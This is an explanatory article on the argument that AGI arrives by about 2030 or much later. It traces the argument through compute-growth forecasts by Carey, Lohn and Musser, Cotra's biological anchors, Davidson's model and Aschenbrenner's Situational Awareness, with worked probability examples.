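# The argument that AGI comes by about 2030 or much later: who made it and what each version claims

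## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans at most cognitive work. Forecasts of its arrival range from a couple of years to several decades, and most give a single date or a smooth spread of dates. Since 2024, several writers have argued instead that AGI will arrive by about 2030 or, if not, probably much later. They reason that the computing power behind recent AI progress is growing too fast for budgets, chip factories and power stations to keep up for more than a few more years.

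People usually refer to the argument by the slogan "this decade or bust." The phrase appears in a heading of *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeated it in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), and the newsletter TheSequence soon used a version of it as a headline, *2030 or Bust?* (2025). The slogan is stricter than the reasoning behind it, so "the 2030-or-later argument" is a better name.

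### Four claims

1. Recent AI progress came largely from inputs that grow several-fold a year, above all computing power.
2. Those inputs cannot keep growing at that rate much beyond 2030.
3. When their growth slows, AI progress slows, and the chance that AGI arrives in any given year falls.
4. Nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs, and the amount may lie within reach of the present scale-up.

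The expected slowdown alone supports only a forecast of slower progress after 2030. The years before 2030 stand out because of the last claim, that the required amount is unknown. If that amount could be almost anything, it is most likely to be reached in the years when progress covers the widest range of possible amounts.

### Counting compute

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation adds or multiplies two numbers. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI trends. In its 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2e25 FLOP, or 2 followed by 25 zeros. The H100, the leading AI chip when the study came out, performs about 1e15 operations a second, so a single H100 running at full speed would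 need more than 600 years to train GPT-4.

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 100 times more compute is two OOMs more. The unit is convenient because growth that multiplies in ordinary numbers adds in OOMs. Training compute for the largest models has grown about 4x a year, or about 0.6 OOMs, since the base-10 logarithm of 4 is about 0.6. At that rate, compute grows by 1.2 OOMs in two years and by 3 OOMs, or a thousandfold, in five.

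| Growth per year | OOMs per year | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12x | 1.08 | 11 months | about 250,000x |
| 4x | 0.60 | 20 months | about 1,000x |
| 3x | 0.48 | 25 months | about 240x |
| 1.5x | 0.18 | 5 years 8 months | about 8x |

Effective compute combines growth in the amount of calculation with improvements in algorithms, which achieve the same result with less calculation. If a company uses 4 times as many FLOP as last year, and its researchers have found methods that make each FLOP go 3 times further, the new training run is worth 12 of the old ones. Those rates come from *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Aschenbrenner assumes about half an OOM a year from each source, or about tenfold in total. The FLOP rate is fairly reliable, but the algorithmic rate is inferred from how much calculation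 older and newer methods need to reach the same score, and it can differ between kinds of task.

The scale-up is the present period, before the expected break, in which compute for AI grows several-fold each year. The slow period follows the break, and in it compute grows only as fast as chip production, chip efficiency and budgets allow.

### How firm the claims are

The claim about past progress has good support, though in a weaker form than some versions give it. Epoch AI attributes "a significant portion" of the improvement in AI to growth in compute, which leaves a good deal for algorithms. But the effort behind algorithms has multiplied too. By 80,000 Hours' count, OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Data centre building had not slowed by June 2026, when Epoch AI reported that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled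 every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year.

Fourfold growth might end around 2030 because it is the product of several smaller growth rates, some of which have ceilings. For instance, developers have lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and that the largest ones will reach that length around 2027. Longer runs had supplied about a third of the total growth since 2018, so growth will slow unless developers can replace that third. Larger projects also take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each further tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it, enough to delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from around 2030 to around 2035.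 These estimates don't tie the slowdown to a particular year, and 80,000 Hours itself gives a range of 2028 to 2032.

The link from slower inputs to slower progress is harder to test, because the slowdown has not happened yet. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of time horizons, as the 2030-or-later argument requires. But the past trends alone cannot show what happens to time horizons when compute growth slows, so the result depends on the model's assumptions. One assumption is that there will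 be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving their successors without more chips.

Nobody has a theory that predicts how much compute AGI needs, but the brain offers a rough comparison. In a comment under Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts a human lifetime at maybe 3e23 FLOP and expects training runs of 1e27 FLOP soon, more than 3,000 times as much. This makes it hard to insist that the required amount must be far out of reach, but it doesn't show that AGI is close. GPT-4 used nearly 70 times the lifetime figure and was nowhere near AGI, presumably because present methods learn so much less than a person does from each example. Nobody knows how many orders of magnitude more compute would make up the difference, and it may be that no amount would be enough without a new method.

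### Why the conclusion is a matter of probability

The yearly chance of AGI is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. A hypothetical example shows how this chance can depend on the growth of compute. Suppose the amount of effective compute AGI needs is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year for five years. That growth covers half the range, so the chance of AGI within the five years is 50%. If AGI has not arrived by then and growth drops to 0.2 OOMs a year, the next year covers 0.2 of the remaining 5 OOMs, and the yearly chance is 4%. If growth had continued at 1 OOM a year, the chance would have been 20%.

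So the chance falls to a fifth of what it would have been. Someone who accepts every number in the example should still give AGI a 12% chance of arriving in the first three years of the slow period. "Probably much later" means that the cumulative chance of AGI takes twelve and a half years to reach 50%, instead of two and a half.

The second half of the argument, that AGI otherwise comes much later, depends on a large drop in growth. If growth fell only from 1 OOM a year to 0.6, the yearly chance of AGI would be 12%, and the cumulative chance would reach 50% in about four years. That is later than it would be without the slowdown, but not much later.

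The drop need not be sudden, either. A reader commenting on Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on how training compute will grow once funding levels off, expects progress to trail compute by a few years. If compute growth slows greatly by 2029, the reader expects progress to become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. Patel immediately corrected his own slogan, saying that he meant something "more like lower marginal probability per year". The October 2026 revision of the 80,000 Hours article gives a roughly 30% chance that the breakthrough comes after 2029 but before 2036, a middle outcome that a strict either-or would exclude.

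### If AI does the research

Proponents usually allow one exception. If AI becomes good enough to do AI research, progress could continue or speed up even as the old inputs run short. This would most directly lift the limit on the number of researchers. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady algorithmic progress requires an ever larger workforce, and 80,000 Hours expects that workforce's growth to start slowing in the early 2030s. Automated researchers are software, so a company could run as many copies as its chips allow. Aschenbrenner thinks millions of them could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

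People disagree about how far automated research would get without many more chips, since testing a new algorithm also takes compute. When it begins matters as much. If it begins during the scale-up, it is one of the ways AGI could come early, as the first half of the argument describes. If it begins in, say, 2033, the second half fails, because the slow period would end soon after starting.

The exception also affects what "by 2030" refers to, so two writers can agree on the year but have different events in mind. *The case for AGI by 2030*, the March 2025 version of the 80,000 Hours article, focuses mainly on AI that can contribute meaningfully to AI research, and says that AI able to do almost all remote work more cheaply than people might well take longer.

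### Three claims that are easy to mistake for it

The argument is that AGI may well come by 2030, and that if it does not, its chance of coming in each later year will be much lower. Each of the invented sentences below resembles this argument but has a different meaning.

Heads of AI companies tend to make predictions like "AGI will be here by 2030." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, said in June 2026 that AGI was only a few years away. Such a prediction doesn't cover what to expect in 2031 if AGI hasn't arrived. Someone can also accept the 2030-or-later argument and still think AGI by 2030 is unlikely. If the range in the example is 25 OOMs instead of 10, the chance of AGI during the five fast years is only 20%, but the yearly chance still drops to a fifth of its earlier level when growth does.

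The claim that "training compute can keep growing fourfold a year until 2030" is about what companies can build. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that a training run of 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, will likely be feasible by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, also projects that growth will continue until then. These findings help show how many orders of magnitude the scale-up can cover, but not whether AGI will be reached within that range. A reader convinced that AGI needs new ideas, however many chips are available, could accept every figure in both studies.

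The argument is that AI progress will slow around 2030, although the word "bust" can suggest that it will stop. Compute keeps growing in the slow period, by about 1.4x a year on Nesov's estimate and about 1.5x on 80,000 Hours' estimate. At those rates a tenfold increase takes roughly six or seven years, compared with 20 months during the scale-up. If progress stopped, the yearly chance of AGI would be close to zero, which the argument's proponents do not claim.

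### The main texts by date

- **June 2024:** Aschenbrenner argues that AGI comes during this decade's one-time scale-up or may be a long way out.
- **August 2024:** Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI study how large training runs can get by 2030, without forecasting AGI.
- **March 2025, revised October 2026:** 80,000 Hours presents the years around 2030 as a race between AI's growing usefulness and its rising costs.
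- **2025, by 1 May:** Nesov calculates that repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050.
- **June 2025:** Patel writes that the yearly probability of AGI "craters" after 2030.

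## Early forecasts that rapid compute growth would end

Most parts of the 2030-or-later argument predate 2024. Between 2018 and 2023, forecasters estimated when growth in training compute would become unaffordable, what levels compute might pass before then, and the resulting chance of AGI in each year. Nobody combined all three estimates, and the first dates they gave for the end of rapid growth have already passed.

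### What OpenAI's trend would cost

In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), which most later writers call "AI and Compute", Dario Amodei, Danny Hernandez and colleagues estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.4 months. Better chips explained some of this growth, but most of it came from researchers paying to use more chips at once. The hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI thought the trend could continue for "several more years".

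Two months later, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, Ryan Carey (2018) calculated how long anyone could pay for this growth in compute. Carey assumed that the price of a calculation would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. With compute growing tenfold a year, the cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost roughly $10 million. A technology company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and the US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, as it once did on the Manhattan Project. Companies could therefore keep up for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The government could keep up for 4.3 tenfold increases in cost, which would take five or six years and end in 2023 or 2024. If new hardware made computing a thousand times cheaper than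 expected, the trend might last about ten years, until 2028.

Carey also worked out which levels of compute the trend would pass before it ended. One candidate for the amount AGI needs is the compute needed to simulate a human brain through 18 years of childhood. A median estimate is about 6e26 FLOP, nearly 30 times what GPT-4 later used, and the trend would have reached it within 3.5 years. But if the simulation had to include the chemistry inside brain cells, it could take ten million times more compute, and the money would run out before the trend reached that level. Compute would then grow only at the pace of Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years, and Carey thought such levels were "likely decades away". Simulating the whole evolution of the brain, a benchmark Carey took from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, was also at least decades away.

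By July 2018, Carey had described a short window of fast compute growth, followed by a long wait for anything not achieved within it. He did not give a probability that AGI would arrive in that window.

People also disagreed about whether fast compute growth made early AGI more likely. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that AGI might be near. Ben Garfinkel argued the opposite in a reply for AI Impacts, *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*. He reasoned that if compute had been growing faster than people thought, each increase had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain. A further reply, *On AI and Compute*, accepted that the trend would soon stop but raised the possibility that AI systems would have more compute than the brain by then.

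Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the cost calculation for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. They kept the 3.4-month doubling time and used the price of renting Google's AI chips, about $450 for one petaFLOPS-day (roughly 9e19 FLOP). The trend implied a model costing over $450 million by the end of 2021. In May 2023 the cost would pass the $13 billion spent on finding the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would pass US GDP. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would pass GDP in May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already.

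Lohn and Musser expected the supply of chips, as well as money, to limit growth. They estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and that, if the trend continued, a single model would occupy all of them for three years by the end of 2025. If the true number of chips were ten times higher, that point would come only a year later. Better algorithms couldn't fill the gap either. Between 2012 and 2018, algorithmic improvements had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance by a factor of 25, while the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 300,000. Lohn and Musser expected AI progress to depend more on new algorithms and specialised applications from then on.

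### The trend broke, but rapid growth did not end

The tenfold trend ended earlier than the dates Carey had calculated. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, written in 2021, reported that compute for the largest training run had doubled less than once since 2018, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million. No company had come near its spending limit, so cost cannot explain the slowdown. Carey had warned that the dates were upper bounds and that growth might stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than expected.

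Extending Lohn and Musser's trend line to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, gives a training run about 90 times larger than the one Epoch AI estimates for that model. GPT-4 still used more than 60 times as much compute as GPT-3. Lohn and Musser were right that tenfold growth couldn't last, but scaling was far from over. Growth of around fourfold a year was enough to produce much more capable models, and companies could afford it for longer.

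By Carey's own method, if compute grows fourfold a year instead of tenfold and everything else stays the same, spending takes roughly 8 to 12 years from 2018 to rise from $10 million to $200 billion. The money then runs out between late 2026 and 2030. The later argument therefore uses much the same arithmetic as a forecast whose dates have passed, but with a slower growth rate. That is a reason to be suspicious of any exact year, though not a reason to expect several-fold growth to continue forever.

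### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned the comparison between needed and affordable compute into a full forecast. She released it in September 2020 through the post *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that many of the numbers were still in flux. The forecast is about transformative AI, which Cotra defines as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so the world economy doubles about every two and a half years instead of every 25. A system could do this without matching people at everything.

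Cotra first estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), she puts the human brain at about 1e15 operations a second, reasoning that each synapse fires about once a second and does the equivalent of one to ten operations each time. She assumes an AI model would be about ten times larger, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. The compute needed to train it then depends mostly on how long the model must act before it learns whether it did well. Predicting the next word gives feedback at once, a game of StarCraft gives it after ten minutes, and a scientific project might take years to give it.

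Cotra combines several such estimates, or "anchors", each with a weight for how likely it is to be the cheapest route that works.

| Anchor | Assumption | Rough training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns as efficiently as a child | 1e24 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within minutes | 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | Between the short and long horizons | 30% |
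| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after weeks or years | 1e38 FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | Slightly above the short horizon | 10% |
| Evolution | Training must repeat the work of evolution | 1e41 FLOP | 10% |
| None | No route in the table works | No estimate | 10% |

Each anchor has its own wide margin of error, and the combined distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude.

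She then forecasts how much compute a developer could buy. In her forecast, spending on the largest training run climbs steeply to about $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it levels off at about 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. After that, it can grow only as fast as that economy, about 3% a year. The compute that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, and every two to three years better algorithms halve the compute a task requires. Both improvements also eventually reach limits.

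The chance that transformative AI is within reach by a given year is the share of the distribution below the compute available that year. Scott Alexander's 2022 review *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Cotra's results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's overall judgement at the time was similar. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalls it as roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

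### Why Cotra's yearly chance falls

The cumulative figures imply an average yearly chance for each period.

| Period | Cumulative chance at the end | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2031 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2031 to 2052 | 50% | 2.8% |
| 2052 to 2100 | Almost 80% | 1.9% |

The yearly chance nearly triples and then drops by about a third. Some of that drop would happen however fast compute grew, because by then the most likely amounts of compute have been tried without success, and the cases in which no anchor works make up more of the remaining probability.

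Let *p* be the probability that the required compute lies in the next order of magnitude, *v* the number of orders of magnitude that developers cover in a year, and *R* the probability that the required compute is above the present level. The chance of reaching the required compute in a given year is then about *pv/R*. When spending reaches its ceiling, *v* falls but *p* and *R* stay the same at that moment, so the yearly chance falls in proportion to *v*.

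On Cotra's central figures, spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042. Until then, effective compute grows by about 0.39 OOMs a year: 0.15 from spending, 0.12 from cheaper computing and 0.12 from better algorithms. Afterwards, spending adds only 0.01 a year and the total drops to about 0.25, so the yearly chance of AGI falls by about 35%. In the actual model, growth slows gradually, so this fall would take some years.

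Cotra's forecast already follows the same pattern as the 2030-or-later argument, but the drop is mild and comes more than a decade later. By the 2040s, cheaper chips and better algorithms supply most of the growth in her forecast, so progress depends less on spending than in the later versions.

The formula also gives the 2020s a low yearly chance, even though spending rises fastest then, because Cotra assigns little probability to the amounts of compute that developers could reach in those years. She told Filan that machine learning had always needed far more practice than people do, and that if $1 million were enough to train a transformative model, somebody would probably have done it already. She also called the choice of weights the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Giving every anchor equal weight hardly changed the chance of transformative AI within 30 years but greatly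 changed the chance within five or ten, so any argument that AGI is likely this decade depends on the part of the distribution that her method determines least precisely.

Cotra complained to Filan of an "artificial bi-modality" among people who expected AGI either any day now or in 70 years. She hoped her report would support a single broad hump of probability instead. That is compatible with a yearly chance of AGI that falls after the scale-up.

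### Faster algorithms and Davidson's feedback loop

Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model in January 2023, titled *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He kept the premise that AGI arrives when growing effective compute passes an uncertain requirement, and he added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. That possibility is the main exception to the argument that AGI comes by about 2030 or much later. The update moved the median forecast for AGI from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten.

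Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing but greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers for her estimate of algorithmic progress, the part she said she had spent the least time on. The retrospective draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x a year according to that data. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, its forecast for AGI moved to 2030.

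That result shows how much the timing depends on the inputs, but it isn't independent evidence for 2030, because the distribution of required compute is still a judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, also rejected the idea that AGI must be far off if present methods are slow. He expected researchers to look for a new approach and probably find one well before the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten notes that no shift to a new approach had occurred by February 2026. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to the "or much later" half of the argument, since researchers who can't get much more compute have more reason to look for methods that need less of it.

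Carey gave no odds for AGI, Lohn and Musser did not forecast it, and Cotra assigned the highest yearly chances to years after 2030. In "this decade or bust" in 2024, Aschenbrenner described effective compute as growing tenfold a year, expected the scale-up to end around 2030, and argued strongly that AGI could come first. Epoch AI's feasibility study, published two months later, added a detailed estimate of how large training runs could become by around 2030.

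## Aschenbrenner's case for counting orders of magnitude instead of years

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and has said the company dismissed him that spring, as Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. By the time the essay came out, he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he had a financial interest in the growth he forecast. The 2030-or-later argument takes up fewer than three of the essay's 165 pages, in "Racing through the OOMs: It's this decade or bust", an addendum to the opening chapter.

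Most of the chapter is about an earlier date. Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", though he says the error bars are large. By AGI he means a system that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he expects such systems to automate basically any job that people can do remotely. The addendum explains why one might still expect AGI around this decade if 2027 is too early, and a long wait if the scale-up ends without it.

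### From years to orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner used to doubt that AGI was close, because putting so much probability on a single decade seemed like the familiar mistake of thinking one's own time is special. Since nobody knows what AGI requires, he thought it more reasonable to spread the probability over many decades. He changed his mind when he concluded that the uncertainty is about how much effective compute AGI requires. On that view, forecasters should spread their probability over orders of magnitude of effective compute, and so give more of it to years in which effective compute grows by more orders of magnitude.

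The argument depends on measuring the compute needed for AGI in orders of magnitude (OOMs) rather than plain FLOP. If every FLOP total up to some maximum were equally likely, 90% of the probability would lie in the last order of magnitude, and AGI would almost certainly be far away. An even spread over OOMs instead makes a requirement between 1e27 and 1e28 FLOP as likely as one between 1e34 and 1e35. This even spread is an assumption, though a sensible starting point for someone who doesn't know even the rough size of the requirement.

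Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute will grow by about 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in four years and by more than 10 over the whole decade. Moore's law, in its best years, delivered 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade. The comparison is a little unfair, because Moore's law covers only hardware and about half of his 10 OOMs come from better algorithms. But by his figures, raw training compute alone has grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year, or 5 a decade, which is three to five times the rate of Moore's law.

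His two trend rates, half an OOM a year from compute and half from algorithms, add up to only 4 OOMs in four years. The shortfall comes mostly from when the count starts. The four years run from GPT-4's release in 2023 to the end of 2027, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so more than five years of growth separate it from a model trained at the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner also gives a range of 3 to 6 OOMs for the period, and the top of that range requires a training cluster (a group of chips wired together to train one model) costing $100 billion or more by 2027.

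Aschenbrenner's claim about dates is looser than his slogan. He says that if the scale-up doesn't produce AGI "in the next 5-10 years", which from June 2024 means 2029 to 2034, AGI "might be a long way out". He gives no probability for either outcome and accepts that people can disagree about the median date. He insists only that the modal year, the single most likely year, should fall later this decade or so. He also credits the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett with a related chart that considers only compute and biological bounds, a comparison similar to the one Cotra made with her anchors.

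### Three gains that happen only once

Aschenbrenner argues that the slow period will come because the present growth depends on one-time gains in spending, chip design and algorithms.

Spending has risen the most. Developers once thought it outrageous to spend $1 million on a model, and Aschenbrenner expects clusters costing $100 billion or $1 trillion by the end of the decade. He regards that as roughly the limit of what large companies, or even whole economies, can afford. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, and at about 2% a year a tenfold increase takes 116 years.

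AI chips have improved faster than Moore's law because their designers specialised them. Developers moved from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, and manufacturers then adapted those chips to the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Chips also process more numbers at once by using less precise ones, which take 8 bits each on the H100, compared with 64 in traditional supercomputing. This can't continue indefinitely, because a number needs at least one bit. Aschenbrenner expects AI chips to be fully specialised by 2030, with little improvement left beyond the ordinary progress of chipmaking.

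Algorithms have no such obvious limit. He expects companies to spend tens of billions of dollars on algorithmic research this decade and to find many of the easier improvements. Progress should then slow, because most of the talented scientists and engineers will already be working on AI, so the research effort can't keep multiplying. He calls algorithmic progress the hardest of the three to predict and the main source of uncertainty about the 2030s.

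How far growth falls depends almost entirely on that last prediction. Aschenbrenner assumes that a dollar buys about 35% more compute each year, a gain of 0.13 OOMs. Raw compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, so higher spending accounts for the other 0.37 or so. Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, it adds less than 0.01 OOMs a year. If chips and algorithms then kept improving at their present rates, effective compute would still grow by about 0.64 OOMs a year, compared with 1.0 during the scale-up. For growth to fall as low as 0.25, algorithmic progress would have to slow to about a fifth of its present rate. The end of the spending boom is the best-supported part of the argument, but it would produce only a moderate slowdown by itself.

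### A worked example

Suppose the effective compute that AGI needs is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 15 OOMs, counting from the end of 2024. Suppose also that effective compute grows by 1.25 OOMs a year until the end of 2030 and by 0.25 OOMs a year after that. The 1.25 figure comes from Aschenbrenner's estimate of 5 OOMs in four years, and the other numbers are illustrative and not his.

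Growth covers 7.5 OOMs, half of the range, in the six years to the end of 2030, so spreading the probability evenly over OOMs gives a 50% chance of AGI by then. The other 7.5 OOMs take 30 years, until the end of 2060. Spreading the probability evenly over all 36 years instead gives only a 17% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Both forecasts assume AGI by the end of 2060, and they differ only because one spreads the probability over OOMs and the other over years.

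AGI has a 14% chance of arriving in 2030 if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, and a 3.3% chance of arriving in 2031 if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. The next table shows results for different ranges and later growth rates, with early growth kept at 1.25 OOMs a year.

| Range of possible requirements | Growth after 2030, per year | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance in 2031 if not before | Year in which the range runs out |
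|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 OOMs | 0.25 OOMs | 75% | 10% | 2040 |
| 15 OOMs | 0.25 OOMs | 50% | 3.3% | 2060 |
| 25 OOMs | 0.25 OOMs | 30% | 1.4% | 2100 |
| 15 OOMs | 0.40 OOMs | 50% | 5.3% | 2049 |
| 15 OOMs | 0.65 OOMs | 50% | 8.7% | 2042 |

The width of the range determines how likely AGI is by 2030, and no measurement establishes that width. Widening the range from 10 OOMs to 25 cuts the chance from 75% to 30%. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, the later growth rate determines whether it comes much later. At 0.25 OOMs a year, it has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2045. At 0.65, roughly the rate that remains if only the spending boom ends, it has an even chance of arriving by late 2036, which few people would call much later.

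Aschenbrenner treats it as certain that the modal year for AGI comes before the slowdown. An even spread also guarantees this, but someone with a different spread can reject it. Suppose a forecaster gives the nearer 7.5 OOMs only 10% of the probability and the farther 7.5 OOMs 90%. Each year up to 2030 then gets about 1.7%, and each year from 2031 to 2060 gets 3%, so the most likely years come after the scale-up. With these dates, a forecaster should agree with Aschenbrenner about the modal year if they give AGI at least a 17% chance of arriving during the scale-up, and disagree otherwise. Cotra's 2020 forecast had its highest yearly chances after 2030 for a similar reason.

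### Progress that the scale leaves out

Even if this arithmetic is right, OOMs of effective compute may be the wrong thing to count. Aschenbrenner attributes much of the progress since 2020 to what he calls "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, let them write out their reasoning before they answer, and give them tools such as a web browser. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the basic version of GPT-4 completed 5% of a set of tasks, while the version OpenAI released completed 20%. Better training and tools later raised the figure to nearly 40%.

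One critic of the essay called the OOM a nebulous unit and asked whether it measured compute, effective compute or capabilities. The critic also described the essay as a story about something ill-defined growing exponentially, without real evidence. Another commenter complained that the claims about unhobbling lacked any rigour. A reader who shared some of the critic's other concerns replied to the question about units by quoting the essay's breakdown of progress into compute, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling.

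The reply works for compute and algorithmic efficiency, since researchers can estimate both in FLOP, but not for unhobbling. Aschenbrenner proposes at one point to count all three in effective compute, but later concedes that unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale, and he leaves it out of his base estimate of 5 OOMs.

His own examples show why no single rate converts these gains into compute. Human raters preferred a small model trained on human feedback to a model more than 100 times larger without that training. Having a model write out its reasoning improved results on mathematics problems by more than a tenfold increase in compute would. Epoch AI surveyed several such techniques and found gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more compute on many benchmarks. The figures can't simply be multiplied together, because being preferred to a model 100 times larger doesn't give a model 100 times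 more compute for research.

Aschenbrenner's most ambitious conversion is between the time a model spends thinking and the amount of training it gets. In mid-2024 models could use a few hundred tokens (fragments of words) coherently on a problem, which he compares to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to several months of work. In the board game Hex, about 1.2 OOMs more thinking could replace 1 OOM more training. He reasons that if the same rate held for office work, 4 OOMs more thinking might be worth about 3 OOMs more training, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A board game is weak evidence for that rate, but later results supported his general prediction that models would gain from thinking longer. Within a year DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71% with no additional pretraining.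 It used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for right answers.

This matters for the addendum because unhobbling turns a chatbot into a remote worker in Aschenbrenner's forecast. If AGI needs both enough effective compute and a set of techniques that nobody has yet found, then no number of OOMs is enough by itself. One way to repair the argument is to say that every new technique lowers the amount of compute AGI needs. After 2030, when compute growth slows, the yearly chance of AGI would then fall less than compute growth does if researchers keep finding such techniques, and further if they run out, as Aschenbrenner thinks they eventually will.

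A shortage of data could also weaken the link between compute and ability. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large public archive of web pages contains about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Developers can repeat the same text, but the benefit almost vanishes after about 16 repetitions. Aschenbrenner expects companies to solve the problem with synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and compares this to AlphaGo, which first imitated human players and then surpassed them by playing against itself. But he also sees a real chance that progress stalls. In that case, developers could add OOMs of compute on schedule, gain little ability from them, and end the decade without AGI.

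### The trillion-dollar cluster

A later chapter of the essay, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, extends the trend of 0.5 OOMs a year to the largest training clusters. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.

| Year | Growth since GPT-4's cluster | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | About 10,000 | About $500 million | About 10 MW |
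| About 2024 | 1 OOM | About 100,000 | Billions | About 100 MW |
| About 2026 | 2 OOMs | About 1 million | Tens of billions | About 1 GW |
| About 2028 | 3 OOMs | About 10 million | Hundreds of billions | About 10 GW |
| About 2030 | 4 OOMs | About 100 million | Over $1 trillion | About 100 GW |

The costs are for building the whole cluster, not renting it for one training run. An H100 costs about $25,000, and chips make up about half of a cluster's cost, so a cluster with GPT-4's 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost roughly $500 million. Ten thousand times as many at the same price would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner lowers this to roughly $1 trillion by applying the 35% yearly improvement in compute per dollar, which compounds to a factor of six in six years. He assumes each H100-equivalent uses 1 kW of power throughout. A 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 TWh, more than a fifth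 of US electricity production.

He considers this feasible and proposes powering the cluster with natural gas. About 1,200 new wells could supply 100 GW, and the power plants would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of the cluster's price. Making the chips would take roughly a year of all advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most such chips. As a precedent for the spending, he cites Britain in the 1840s, when private railway investment over the decade totaled about 40% of a year's GDP.

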